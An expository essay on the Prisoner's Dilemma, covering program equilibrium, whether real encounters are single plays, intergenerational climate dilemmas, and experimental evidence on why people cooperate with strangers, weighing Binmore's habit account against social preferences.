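### Programs that read each other

Players can make conditional commitments without a signed contract by having computer programs play for them. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. Suppose Adam submits a program that cooperates if the text of Eve's program is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If Eve submits the same program, both get 2. If she submits anything else, Adam's program defects and she gets at most 1. Each player's best reply to this program is therefore to submit the same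 one.

This setup only partly resembles Hofstadter's exchange between superrational traders. In Hofstadter's version, Eve's sealed bag stays the same whatever Adam decides, but here her program responds to the text he submits. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept this argument for cooperation while rejecting Hofstadter's.

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will defect against programs that do the same thing in slightly different words. In 2014 Bárász, Christiano and colleagues studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other even if their texts differ, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Here S is the statement that both programs cooperate. Both would cooperate if they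 could prove S, so by the theorem they can prove it.

Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a simpler method that uses simulation. With a small probability *e*, Adam's program cooperates regardless of what Eve's program does. Otherwise it simulates Eve's program playing against his own and copies her program's move. The random cooperation keeps two such programs from simulating each other endlessly. If Eve submits a program that always defects, she averages 1 + 2*e*. When *e* is below 1/2, this is less than the 2 she would get by cooperating. Two programs of this type always cooperate, because every chain of simulations ends in a cooperative move that the others copy.

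Tennenholtz proved a counterpart of the folk theorem for programs that play once, so cooperation is again only one possible equilibrium. Others include unequal bargains and two programs that always defect.

Program equilibrium assumes the transparency that Binmore doubts people have. It also needs a machine that shows each player's true program to the other and runs it unchanged. If Adam could swap his program after Eve's had read it, he would switch to one that defects. The players still make best replies, as Binmore requires, but they choose programs instead of moves.

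## Whether real encounters are single plays

Binmore concludes that two people will defect if they have the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and nobody's later behaviour towards them depends on what they do. Someone can accept this argument and still think that such single plays are rare, in which case his conclusion seldom settles what anyone should do.

Binmore thinks single plays are rare in real life. He treats human social life as a repeated game and the single play as an extreme case. He and many of his critics therefore agree that people usually have good reason to cooperate. They disagree about encounters that look isolated, and some critics have tried to show that even these contain a repeated game.

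### Why single-play dilemmas may be rare

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, point out that early humans travelled on foot and lived in small populations. They met many of the same people repeatedly, often for decades, and meeting someone once was a sign that they might meet again. Delton and colleagues add that nobody can be certain during an encounter that it is a single play. While both people are alive, they could meet again by accident or on purpose, so the encounter becomes a single play only afterwards, for instance when one of them dies.

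The chance that matters to Adam, however, is the chance that someone will respond later to what he did. It could be smaller than the chance of meeting Eve again, because she may not recognise him, or larger, because other people may remember what he did even after she dies.

An isolated encounter may also lack the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, count almost 16,000 articles about the game since 1960 in the JSTOR archive, but find very few that apply it carefully to real events. A price war between two petrol stations may look like a Prisoner's Dilemma, but anyone applying the game to it would have to show that the ways it differs from the game do not matter.

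The best-known detailed application is Axelrod's use of tit-for-tat to explain the informal truces of the First World War. Northcott and Alexandrova compare it with the historical research Axelrod relied on. Soldiers typically answered a breach with about three times as much force, whereas a tit-for-tat player would have used equal force. Breaches were common, though two tit-for-tat players would never start one. Truces existed only about a quarter of the time, almost always between non-elite units. Axelrod's model does not explain why other units kept fighting. Soldiers also came to see keeping a truce as a moral duty, which Axelrod conceded might be best described as a change in their payoffs, and so perhaps as a different game.

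The soldiers faced each other repeatedly, so their case cannot show how often people meet a dilemma only once. Northcott and Alexandrova's evidence from biology bears more directly on the payoffs. They quote Clements and Stephens, who wrote in 1995 that there was no empirical evidence of unrelated animals cooperating in any situation where the payoffs were known to fit the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a 2002 paper, Johnson and colleagues doubted several famous examples, including lions that defend territory together, and accepted only one, a virus. Binmore's vampire bats may therefore return favours without being in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

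Northcott and Alexandrova admit that they cannot prove a negative without an exhaustive survey. If researchers rarely measure payoffs, they will rarely confirm a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if many exist. The lack of confirmed cases is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls a situation "obviously" a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a weaker reason to think such situations hardly ever occur.

### Getting from a situation to a game

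An observer can often find out how much money or how many years in prison each outcome brings. But on Hausman's view, payoffs are a player's overall comparisons between outcomes, so the observer still has to work out how each player ranks them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the prisoners' story, both prisoners care much more about their own freedom than about each other's welfare. Without that detail, the same prison terms would fit several different games.

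Knowing what the players did may not show whether they were in a Prisoner's Dilemma either. Suppose 3, 2, 1 and 0 measure the goods each trader ends up with. Adam cares only about goods, but Eve also dislikes cheating someone who has treated her fairly, and doing so lowers her payoff by 1.5. If Adam's bag is full, she gets 2 by filling her own and 1.5 by leaving it empty. If his is empty, she gets 0 by filling hers and 1 by leaving it empty. She would therefore fill her bag if Adam filled his. But Adam's dominant strategy is to leave his bag empty, and if Eve knows this, she leaves hers empty too.

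Both traders end up with 1, as in the original game, though only Adam has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a common knowledge Prisoner's Dilemma, because the second player defects only after working out what the first will do. If Adam left his bag first and Eve could look inside it, he would fill it, she would fill hers, and both would get 2. Someone who saw the two empty bags and assumed that both traders had the same payoffs would miss this solution.

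### People who can never respond

Single plays might still matter a great deal if a few of them had very large consequences, and climate change is a possible example. MacLean (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemmas, intergenerational asymmetry, and climate change ethics*, describes the global problem as a paradigm of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone does worse when each successfully pursues its own interests. The paper also describes a problem between generations, since people who do not exist yet cannot bargain with the present generation, return its favours or punish it.

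MacLean treats the generational problem as separate from the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it has the defining feature of a single play. People in the distant future cannot reward or punish people living now for their choices about that future.

*A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner, 2006) considers generations that do not overlap and that each choose whether to restrict pollution. Each generation does better by polluting, whatever the others do, but every generation except the first would prefer that all of them restrict pollution. The first would lose by restricting pollution and has no predecessors whose restraint could benefit it, so the payoffs are not those of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

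For example, suppose each generation has a bag of goods worth 1 to itself and 2 to the next, and can either keep it or pass it on. If every generation keeps its bag, each gets 1. If every generation passes its bag on, the first gets 0 and each later one gets 2 from the bag it receives. Each generation gains 1 by keeping its bag. The first generation therefore has no self-interested reason to pass its bag on, and would not even want an agreement that bound every generation to do so.

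Gardiner considers this worse than a Prisoner's Dilemma. People who live at the same time can set up courts or fines, but generations that never coexist cannot enforce anything on each other. Real generations overlap, so children could in principle treat their parents' generation worse for having polluted, but Gardiner thinks this complicates the problem without solving it. He cites an estimate that 17 to 33 percent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere after a thousand years, when nobody will be able to respond to the people who burned them.

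Countries, by contrast, can respond to each other. They also deal with one another over trade and security, which Gardiner says makes a shared-resource problem easier to solve. Some may not be in a dilemma, because they suspect they would be better off with climate change. Northcott and Alexandrova mention a 2007 study in which Sunstein attributed the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to limit emissions, partly to its payoffs not being those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

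Climate change is therefore a poor example of a single-play Prisoner's Dilemma. Countries may have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they meet repeatedly. Distant generations cannot respond to each other, but they do not have those payoffs. Climate change still shows why Binmore's distinction matters, because the success of reciprocity cannot justify restraint for the sake of people in a thousand years. That restraint needs another justification. In the bag example, a generation would pass its goods on if it valued the next generation's goods more than half as much as its own. Gardiner also thinks that protecting future people requires motives that extend beyond one's own generation.

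### A repeated game inside one person

Peterson (2015), in *The inner struggle*, looks for repetition within the players. He starts from a passage in Plato's *Republic* about a man who is thirsty but also feels an urge not to drink. On one interpretation, the man is made up of several subagents with opposing preferences, and his action is the outcome of a game between them. Even if Adam and Eve never meet again, Adam's subagents will meet again at his later decisions. Peterson aims only to show what follows for the Prisoner's Dilemma if people are made up of subagents.

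Suppose one of Adam's subagents wants Eve's goods for nothing, and another wants him to deal honestly. The greedy subagent might give way today because the honest one would otherwise obstruct it tomorrow. Because the subagents interact repeatedly, this arrangement could be an equilibrium under the folk theorem.

But cooperation between Adam's subagents doesn't guarantee that Adam will cooperate with Eve. If both subagents were greedy, they could cooperate by agreeing to leave the bag empty. Repeated play between the subagents leads to a full bag only if some subagent cares about honesty or about Eve, and can punish the others for cheating her. Even then, the folk theorem allows arrangements in which the greedy subagent always gets its way.

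Peterson's approach also changes the game. If the honest subagent usually prevails, Adam would presumably fill his bag even after finding that Eve had filled hers, so by Binmore's definition he is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the table instead records only the greedy subagent's preferences, it leaves out the other subagent, and Adam fills his bag because of a repeated game that the table does not describe. Peterson's theory may explain how people come to deal honestly with strangers, but it does not make cooperation a best reply for someone whose overall payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

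### Not knowing whether the game will recur

A less exotic source of repetition is Adam's uncertainty about whether he will trade with Eve again. Let *r* be the probability that he will. If they do trade again, they will continue every month with a discount factor of 0.9. Adam knows that Eve plays the grim strategy.

If Adam fills his bag, he gets 2 now. If the trade continues, he gets another 2 each month, which is worth 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …), or 18. If he leaves it empty, he gets 3 now and 1 in each later month, which is worth 9. Filling it is better if

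2 + 18*r* > 3 + 9*r*,

so *r* must be more than 1/9. Adam should therefore cooperate even if there is a seven-in-eight chance that he will never trade with Eve again. By cheating, he would gain 1 for certain and risk losing 9.

The threshold depends on how much Adam stands to lose. With a discount factor of 3/4, it rises to 1/3. It also depends on how Eve plays. If she plays grim with probability *g* and otherwise always defects, *rg* must be more than 1/9, so when *g* is 1/2, the chance of recurrence must be more than 2/9. If Eve might not recognise Adam, *r* must be the chance that they trade again and she recognises him.

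Delton and colleagues used simulations to test whether natural selection would produce players who cooperate for this reason. In each generation, the computer paired 500 agents and assigned each pair to either a single Prisoner's Dilemma or a repeated one. The agents did not know which they were in, but each saw a number that tended to be higher in repeated games. They used this number to calculate, as accurately as possible, which kind of game was more likely. They then either played tit-for-tat or defected in every round, and those with higher payoffs had more offspring.

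In the first generation, agents almost always defected when they believed the game was single. The inherited probability of cooperating in that case could then change over 10,000 generations. The table shows three of the results, all from runs in which half the games were repeated. The last column shows how likely repetition would have to be for cooperation to be the better choice, given the bag payoffs and a partner who is certain to reciprocate.

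| Chance that a game believed to be single was repeated | Average rounds in a repeated game | How often agents who believed the game was single cooperated | Chance needed with the bag payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 | 87% | 25% |
| 16% | 10 | 96% | 11% |
| 7% | 10 | 47% | 11% |

With the bag payoffs, cooperation could have been advantageous in only the second case. Delton and colleagues' agents had more to gain, because an agent who cooperated lost 1 and gave its partner 3, whereas a trader who fills a bag loses 1 and gives the other 2. Delton and colleagues describe a ratio of three to one as relatively small. Whether their result applies to early humans therefore depends largely on whether cooperation usually gave the partner at least three times what the cooperator lost.

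In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but how much evidence they needed to believe a game was repeated could evolve. They became very reluctant to conclude a game was single, cooperating in about 60 percent of single games and defecting in only 1 percent of repeated ones. Given the distributions that produced the agents' evidence, these figures imply that agents defected once the chance of repetition fell below about 8 percent. Cooperation in single games also evolved when agents sometimes defected by accident and used the grim strategy, which makes each accident more damaging.

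*Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* presents this as a general result about decisions under uncertainty. If one kind of mistake is much worse than another, natural selection should favour a psychology that often makes the lesser mistake to avoid the worse one. People with such a psychology could be generous without calculating *r* or even expecting to gain.

### Criticism of the simulations

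Later writers questioned how much the result depends on the strategies the agents could use. *Why humans might help strangers* attributes the result to the unforgiving nature of tit-for-tat, and McNally and Tanner discussed forgiveness and more flexible strategies in a 2011 response. In Delton and colleagues' main simulations, an agent that defected in the first round had to keep defecting, even after it became clear that the game was repeated.

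Suppose that in the bag exchange Eve plays tit-for-tat, and Adam leaves an empty bag the first time. If they meet again, he makes amends by filling his bag while she leaves hers empty, and after that they both cooperate. He gains 1 at first and loses 2 the next month, so cooperating from the start is better only if 0.9*r* × 2 is more than 1. The chance of recurrence then has to be above 5/9 rather than 1/9. The threshold is higher because Adam can defect first and still repair the relationship if they meet again.

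Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, argues that this kind of uncertainty can instead explain why people have a psychology suited to norms. Delton and Krasnow (2014) reply that such a complicated explanation is unnecessary. They give the example of a man at an airport whom one may never see again, and ask, "why risk it?" The answer depends on the payoffs and the chance of another meeting. With a grim partner and the bag payoffs, defecting is worth the risk whenever that chance is below 1/9.

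The folk theorem gives some support to Zefferman's side, because a repeated game has equilibria in which everyone defects. In a group where nobody reciprocates, *g* is zero, and cooperation brings no net benefit however likely the players are to meet again. The first generation of agents in Delton and colleagues' simulations almost always cooperated when they believed a game was repeated, so the simulations show how cooperation can spread from repeated games to single ones, but not how it became established in repeated games.

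Two other works question how robust the explanation is. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, regard the cooperation this mechanism produces as fragile. *Super-additive cooperation* reports that when people can vary how much they give, instead of only cooperating or defecting, repeated interaction does not reliably support cooperation on its own. The basic calculation is sound, but whether this process made people as generous to strangers as they are is much less certain.

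### Whether uncertainty answers Binmore

Adam's calculation fits Binmore's argument. He fills his bag because doing so may bring him more later, and he would leave it empty if *r* were zero. When he chooses, he is in a larger game that may have further rounds. If he never sees Eve again, he ends up with 1 less than he could have had, but he still made the better choice given what he knew. Delton and colleagues, whose paper had Binmore as its guest editor, agree that always defecting would be the equilibrium strategy if there were no future exchanges, and nothing in the paper contradicts his view.

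Uncertainty does change how often Binmore's conclusion applies. A person who is fairly sure that an encounter is isolated may still have good reason to cooperate, so many encounters that look like single plays are not single plays for the purpose of deciding what to do. But defecting can be Adam's best reply even if he is not certain that he will never meet Eve again. With these payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, any chance of recurrence below 1/9 is too small to support cooperation. Binmore's conclusion is therefore relevant even if, as Delton and colleagues claim, no encounter is ever certain to be single.

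### Recognising a single-play dilemma

To show that an encounter is a single-play dilemma, a researcher needs to know how both people would choose in Binmore's one-person problems, since one may be willing to return a favour while the other is not. The researcher also needs to know whether both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. This evidence has to come from outside the encounter, because two people who defect may have defected for other reasons.

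The researcher also needs evidence about later consequences. They could follow people who cooperated and people who defected, and check whether former partners or anyone else treated them differently. In the Antwerp diamond market, this would quickly show that a one-time deal was part of a larger game. People's expectations also matter, because they may cooperate out of concern for a reputation that nobody is tracking. If they behave differently when they can hide their names, they probably did not regard the original encounter as isolated.

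Television game shows are among the real situations most like an experiment. Northcott and Alexandrova mention Split or Steal, the final round of *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants secretly choose whether to split a prize or try to steal it. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that contestant gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant whose opponent steals gets no money either way, so in monetary terms the game is only what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls a weak Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting is never worse than cooperating but is not always better. The contestants may never meet again, but their friends, colleagues and employers can watch what they did. Anonymous laboratory experiments can remove this audience and make defecting pay more money whatever the other player does.

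## What people do in single-play experiments, and why

Many people cooperate in anonymous single-play experiments, even though they would earn more money by defecting. Binmore and other economists disagree about the reason, and much of their disagreement is about what happens when the same people keep playing.

### First plays and later plays

In the simplest design, each person plays only one game. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) used this design with four versions of the game that differed only in what two cooperators earned. As that reward rose, cooperation increased from 23 to 60 percent. The players also expected more cooperation when the reward was higher, and their guesses were close to the actual rates.

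To see how practice affects cooperation, researchers have people play many times, with a new opponent each time. They must choose the pairings carefully, because in a closed group one person's defection can spread and come back to him, as in Kandori's model. In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) divided 40 students at the University of Iowa into two groups and paired them across the groups for twenty plays. Nobody met the same person twice, and no student's choice could affect anyone he or she would meet later. T, R, P and S were 1,000, 800, 350 and 0 points, and more points gave a student a better chance of winning $1. The students cooperated in 38 percent of the first ten plays and 22 percent of the last ten.

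Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2004) used the same kind of pairing with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played both single and repeated games. After an unpaid practice match, 26 percent cooperated in their first paid single play, but only about 6 percent did by the seventh.

The payoffs may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. In Iowa, a student gained 200 points by cheating a cooperator, less than half of the 450 that each player gained when both cooperated instead of both defecting. In Los Angeles, a player gained 25 or 35 points by cheating a cooperator, depending on the session, and 30 from joint cooperation. Those two gains are closer in size, as in the bag exchange, where both are 1.

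In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by contrast, Andreoni and Miller (1993) had one group play 200 single plays, the longest run of them. They found a consistent pattern of cooperation that did not deteriorate, and concluded that people bring a "homemade altruism" with them from outside. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, report that the group's cooperation rate was below 30 percent in the last ten plays. Cheating a cooperator gained 1.67 times as much as joint cooperation did, so the temptation was stronger than in the bag exchange.

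Binmore often relies on the claim that somewhat more than half of all people cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and these results give it mixed support. Charness and colleagues got such rates only when joint cooperation paid well. Dal Bó's 26 percent is far lower, though his students had already had some practice. The rate depends so much on the payoffs that no single figure describes first plays.

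Binmore also writes, drawing on surveys by John Ledyard and David Sally, that 90 percent of people end up contributing nothing in public goods games. In these games, several people can pay into a common project, as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment in Zurich. Andreozzi describes the same surveys more loosely, as showing contributions that start high and fall close to zero. Binmore's figure fits Dal Bó's experiment, where about 94 percent defected in the seventh single play. But in Iowa only 78 percent of the later choices were defections, and in Zurich's changing groups without punishment, the final share of non-contributors was also below 90 percent. Cooperation usually falls with practice, but how far it falls varies a good deal.

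Pooling many studies doesn't easily settle the point. *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* describes a meta-analysis of experiments from 1956 to 2017 that measured cooperation by the overall rate in each study or, where people could give part of their money, by the percentage they gave. An average of 40 percent could therefore mean that four people in ten gave everything or that everybody gave 40 percent. Such averages are useful for comparing decades, but they hide the effect of practice because the overall rate for a long experiment combines its first plays with its last.

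### Preferences that include the other player

Herbert Gintis, Ernst Fehr and other economists explain cooperation in single plays by social preferences, meaning that people care about other people's gains, fairness or returning favours. Gintis argues for strong reciprocity, a built-in preference for returning favours and punishing people who don't, even when this means a loss and brings no later benefit.

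In the simplest model of social preferences, a player puts a fixed weight *w* on the other player's payoff. In the bag exchange, filling a bag lowers Adam's payoff by 1 and raises Eve's by 2. If Adam's *w* is above 1/2, cooperating is his dominant strategy, so he is no longer playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Andreozzi points out that an altruist who cooperates in an experiment is therefore not being irrational.

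With other payoffs, the weight Adam needs can depend on what the other player does. Cooperating with a cooperator costs him T − R and gives the other player R − S. Cooperating with a defector costs him P − S and gives the other player T − P. He therefore prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if

*w* > (T − R)/(R − S),

and with a defector if

*w* > (P − S)/(T − P).

| | T, R, P, S | Weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator | Weight needed to cooperate with a defector |
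|---|---|---|---|
| **Bag exchange** | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Cooper and colleagues** | 1000, 800, 350, 0 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| **Dal Bó, first version** | 100, 65, 35, 10 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| **Dal Bó, second version** | 100, 75, 45, 10 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

A student with a weight of 0.4 would defect in the bag exchange. In Iowa, the same student would cooperate if he thought the chance of meeting a cooperator was above 43 percent. Since the actual chance was 38 percent at first and 22 percent later, he would have cooperated only while he overestimated it. Cooperation can therefore decline because people learn about each other, even if their preferences stay the same.

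These formulas may also explain why cooperation rose with the reward in Charness and colleagues' experiment. If R in the bag exchange went up from 2 to 2.5, the weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator would fall from 1/2 to 1/5.

A dislike of inequality can explain why someone in the bag exchange itself would cooperate only with people who cooperate. A fixed weight can't, because both thresholds are 1/2. In a theory by Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, people lose some satisfaction when they end up ahead of others or behind them. Suppose Adam loses a fraction *b* of any amount by which he is ahead. If he cheats Eve, he is 3 ahead, so the outcome is worth 3 − 3*b* to him. If *b* is more than 1/3, this is less than the 2 he gets from an honest exchange. If Eve's bag is empty, he still prefers to leave his own empty, because filling it would leave him with less and put him behind. He is then in a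 Stag Hunt, so he will fill his bag only if he trusts Eve to fill hers.

Cooper and colleagues tried to estimate how many of their students had social preferences. They assumed that some people get a "warm glow" from cooperating, which adds to their payoff whatever the other player does. In Iowa, a glow worth more than 350 points would make cooperating dominant, and one between 200 and 350 would make it worthwhile only for someone who thought the other player was likely enough to cooperate. They classed students who cooperated more than half the time as altruists and those who cooperated less than half the time as egoists.

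By this measure, there were six altruists in the first ten plays and five in the last ten. The number of egoists grew from 25 to 34, mainly because students who had cooperated exactly half the time began to defect more. This looks like a small, fairly stable group of altruists and a larger group who were learning to defect. Only one student cooperated in all of the last ten plays, so even most of the altruists defected at least once.

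### A habit from repeated games

Binmore thinks people cooperate in experiments out of habit, and he doesn't think social preferences explain most of that cooperation. In his view, the way a researcher presents a game reminds people of a social norm they follow in everyday life. The norm works there because people meet again and can punish anyone who breaks it. They still follow it in the laboratory, even though nobody can punish them. Andreozzi quotes Binmore's comparison with a sailor who still rolls with the waves after stepping ashore.

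Binmore doubts that beginners are maximising anything, so on his view it is a mistake to ask which preferences their choices reveal. He expects game theory to predict behaviour well only if the game is simple, the players have enough at stake, and they have had time to learn by trial and error. Beginners who play repeatedly against new opponents should gradually give up the norm and move to an equilibrium of the single-play game.

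This account also has to explain why practice changes behaviour much more in some games than in others. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, but people often reject low offers. Binmore reports that about ten rounds of practice hardly change this.

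Andreozzi explains why with a small version of the game. The proposer can divide four euros equally or keep three and offer one. Suppose 90 percent of people follow a fairness norm, offering two euros and rejecting one. A proposer who breaks the norm gets three euros one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 30 cents instead of the two euros from an equal split. A responder who starts accepting low offers gains one euro each time one is made, but that happens only one time in ten, so the average gain is 10 cents. Proposers therefore have a strong reason to keep to the norm, while responders have only a weak reason to abandon it.

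In the bag exchange, by contrast, a trader gains 1 by defecting against anybody, however many people follow the norm. Binmore can therefore explain why cooperation falls in the Prisoner's Dilemma while fair offers survive in the ultimatum game. Social preferences can also explain the rejections, since a person may be willing to give up money to avoid an unfair division.

### Whether players notice that the game is single

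The habit explanation is false in its crude form, which holds that people always treat a single play as if it were repeated. Woodward's *Social Preferences in Experimental Economics* (2008) describes several replies to Binmore that make this point. In one experiment, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher had people play ultimatum games against a new opponent each time. Most responders held out for larger offers when later proposers could see what they had accepted before, so they evidently understood the value of a reputation.

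Dal Bó found the same kind of sensitivity in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some of his students played both single plays and repeated games in which a die roll gave a 3/4 chance of another round. In the first paid match, they cooperated in 26 percent of single plays and 40 percent of choices in the repeated games. By the seventh match, cooperation had fallen to 6 percent in single plays and risen to 44 percent in the repeated games.

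So people behave differently from the start, but much of the difference appears only with practice. Binmore's explanation fits this if habit influences beginners without completely controlling them. The students in Dal Bó's experiment also learned to defect where defecting was the only equilibrium, while cooperation persisted where a later round made it worthwhile.

In repeated games that everyone knew would last four rounds, experienced students cooperated 35 percent of the time in the first round and 11 percent in the last. The last round is effectively a single play, and the 11 percent is close to the 9 or 10 percent cooperation rate in Dal Bó's actual single plays over the same matches.

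### The Orma and the harambee

The best example of people bringing a norm into an experiment comes from the Orma in Kenya. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger had them play a public goods game, which her research assistants immediately called the "harambee" game, after a Swahili word for village collections that pay for things such as schools. A real harambee was going on at the time. The players contributed 58 percent of their money on average, which Woodward notes is high compared with many other small societies and with the United States.

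Ensminger suggested that the Orma players trusted each other to contribute because the game reminded them of the harambee. Villagers strictly enforce contributions to a real harambee, but nobody could punish free riders in the experiment. Binmore concludes that we don't need to invent a taste for generosity to explain what the Orma did. They behaved as they would in the repeated game from which they knew the custom.

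Other societies in the same project behaved differently. Among the Machiguenga in Peru, who have few dealings outside the family, people offered an average of 26 percent in the ultimatum game, and hardly anyone rejected an offer. In Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling community, people often offered more than half, and recipients often rejected even these offers. People there commonly refuse gifts in everyday life because accepting would put them under an obligation.

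This is good evidence against the idea that all humans share the same taste for fairness. It is weaker evidence against social preferences in general, because people who grow up with a custom may come to value following it for its own sake. The Orma might have contributed because they expected everyone to follow the harambee, because they thought contributing was right, or both. Binmore points out that the researchers reported no data on learning, and thinks Ensminger's players took part only once. If they had played repeatedly with strangers and then stopped contributing, his explanation would be much stronger.

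The differences between societies are also relevant to whether the habit is inherited, as Delton and colleagues suggested, or learned from the society people grow up in, as Zefferman argues. When he reran their simulations with more strategies, cooperation in single games varied widely and could almost disappear. Binmore's explanation requires only a learned habit, so it doesn't depend on Delton and colleagues being right about human evolution.

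### When cooperation falls and then recovers

People who stop cooperating after a few rounds may have learned that cooperating loses them money, or that others are not doing their share. Supporters of social preferences usually give the second explanation. They base it on experiments in which Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Fehr asked people how much they would contribute if they could choose after the rest of their group. Andreozzi reports that over half were conditional cooperators, who would contribute as long as most of the others did. About 30 percent were selfish, and almost nobody would contribute regardless of what the others did.

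Contributions in a group with this mixture can start high and then decline, even if nobody's preferences change and nobody learns anything about the rules. The conditional cooperators contribute at first because they expect others to do the same. When they discover that some people contribute nothing, they cut back, which makes the remaining contributors cut back too.

Restarting the game helps to separate the two explanations. After contributions have fallen almost to zero, the researcher puts people into new groups. Most of them start contributing again, then reduce their contributions once more. If they had learned that contributing was a mistake, it would be odd for them to repeat it with new partners, but a conditional cooperator has reason to hope that the new group will cooperate more.

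Woodward considers restarts better evidence for social preferences than cooperation in single plays is. He adds that contributions also rise when cooperators can form groups with each other. This again suggests that many people want to contribute if others will.

Andreozzi replies on Binmore's behalf that someone who contributes in the first few rounds after each restart earns only a few cents less than someone who never contributes, so there is little pressure to learn. In the Zurich experiment, for example, a student who contributed 10 of his 20 tokens lost 6 by doing so, while always keeping his tokens would have guaranteed him at least 200 over ten periods.

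Weak incentives could explain why people don't bother to stop contributing altogether. They don't explain why people who have nearly stopped begin again, because a token costs its contributor just as much after a restart as before. A better reply for Binmore might be that a new group reminds people of the old norm. But if one restart can revive the habit, practice has not eliminated it.

### Playing with computers, and asking again every round

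A person who contributes more when others do may care about fairness or may be confused about the game. To tell the difference, Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) had some people play against computers that contributed at random, and asked them the usual questions about how much they would give in response to different contributions. Andreozzi reports that a large share still appeared to be conditional cooperators, although no other person would benefit from their contributions. Burton-Chellew and colleagues concluded that these people were confused.

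This is a serious problem for the questions that researchers use to identify conditional cooperators. People who match a computer's contributions can't be doing so out of concern for the computer's earnings. Researchers therefore can't assume that everyone who matches other humans' contributions has social preferences, though the result doesn't show that all of them are confused. Dal Bó also cites an earlier study by James Andreoni, which found that errors or confusion could explain half of the contributions in single-play public goods experiments.

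*Facing the Grim Truth* reports that some people who played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against computer opponents had a persistent bias towards cooperation. Cooperating with a computer can benefit a player in a repeated game, since the program may respond to it. A bias beyond what this benefit explains fits Binmore's idea of a habit better than it fits concern for another person.

Andreozzi and two colleagues (2020) tested whether people's willingness to cooperate changes with experience. In every round, they asked people how they would respond to each possible contribution by the others, whereas earlier researchers had usually asked only once, at the beginning. If contributions fell only because people came to expect less from others, these answers should have stayed the same. For example, a person who would match a contribution of 10 in the first round should still match it in the tenth.

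Most people answered as conditional cooperators in the early rounds, but by the tenth, about 60 percent answered as purely selfish players. This is the most direct evidence for Binmore's view, because it separates what people would do from what they expect of others. It isn't quite conclusive, since resentment towards free riders could also make people less willing to match later contributions. About 40 percent of the players were also still not purely selfish after ten rounds.

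### The social heuristics hypothesis

In a 2012 paper in *Nature*, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak offered a related explanation, which became known as the social heuristics hypothesis. They proposed that people develop an automatic tendency to cooperate because cooperating usually benefits them in daily life. In an unfamiliar situation such as an anonymous experiment, they may cooperate by intuition but become more selfish if they stop to think.

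Andreozzi considers Binmore a forerunner of this idea. But Binmore expects people to change through experience with the game, whereas Rand and his colleagues thought that a little reflection before playing could be enough. Researchers can test their version by making people choose quickly, which should raise cooperation, or by giving them time to think, which should lower it.

The first results were strong, and a 2019 survey listed more than three hundred related papers. Later evidence is much less clear. Andreozzi cites a 2018 project that repeated social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and concludes that after almost a decade of intense research, the verdict is "still pending".

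Even a reliable effect of time pressure would be hard to interpret. Suppose 20 percent of participants cooperate when they have time to think. If hurrying makes half of all participants choose at random, the cooperation rate rises to 35 percent, even if nobody has an intuition in favour of cooperating. Failing to find the effect would not refute Binmore either, because a habit that people lose only through trial and error could persist even when they have a minute to think.

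### What each explanation leaves unexplained

Social preferences don't easily explain why people match the contributions of computers, or why so many conditional cooperators become selfish within ten rounds. Supporters of the social-preference explanation have also had trouble using behaviour in one game to predict behaviour in another. Binmore's example is Fehr and Schmidt, who said they had used ultimatum games to find the numbers in their theory and then predicted the results of other games. The economist Avner Shaked objected that the ultimatum data only narrowed the numbers to a range. Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had picked 0.6 for the strength of people's dislike of being ahead because it seemed more plausible.

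With that number, Adam would value cheating Eve at 3 − 1.8, or 1.2, and would prefer an honest exchange. With a number below 1/3, he would cheat her. A theory that leaves such numbers open can describe many results after the fact, but it predicts much less. Woodward adds that there is little evidence that people show the same social preferences in different kinds of games, and some evidence that they don't.

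Persistent cooperation is harder for Binmore to explain. Andreoni and Miller's players had two hundred single plays, which should have been enough to lose a habit of cooperating. Embrey and colleagues describe an even longer experiment by Andrew Mao and others, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. About 40 percent remained conditional cooperators who never defected first, even though this cost them a significant amount of money. These were repeated games, so some cooperation could have been profitable, but anyone who wanted only money had hundreds of chances to learn to defect near the end.

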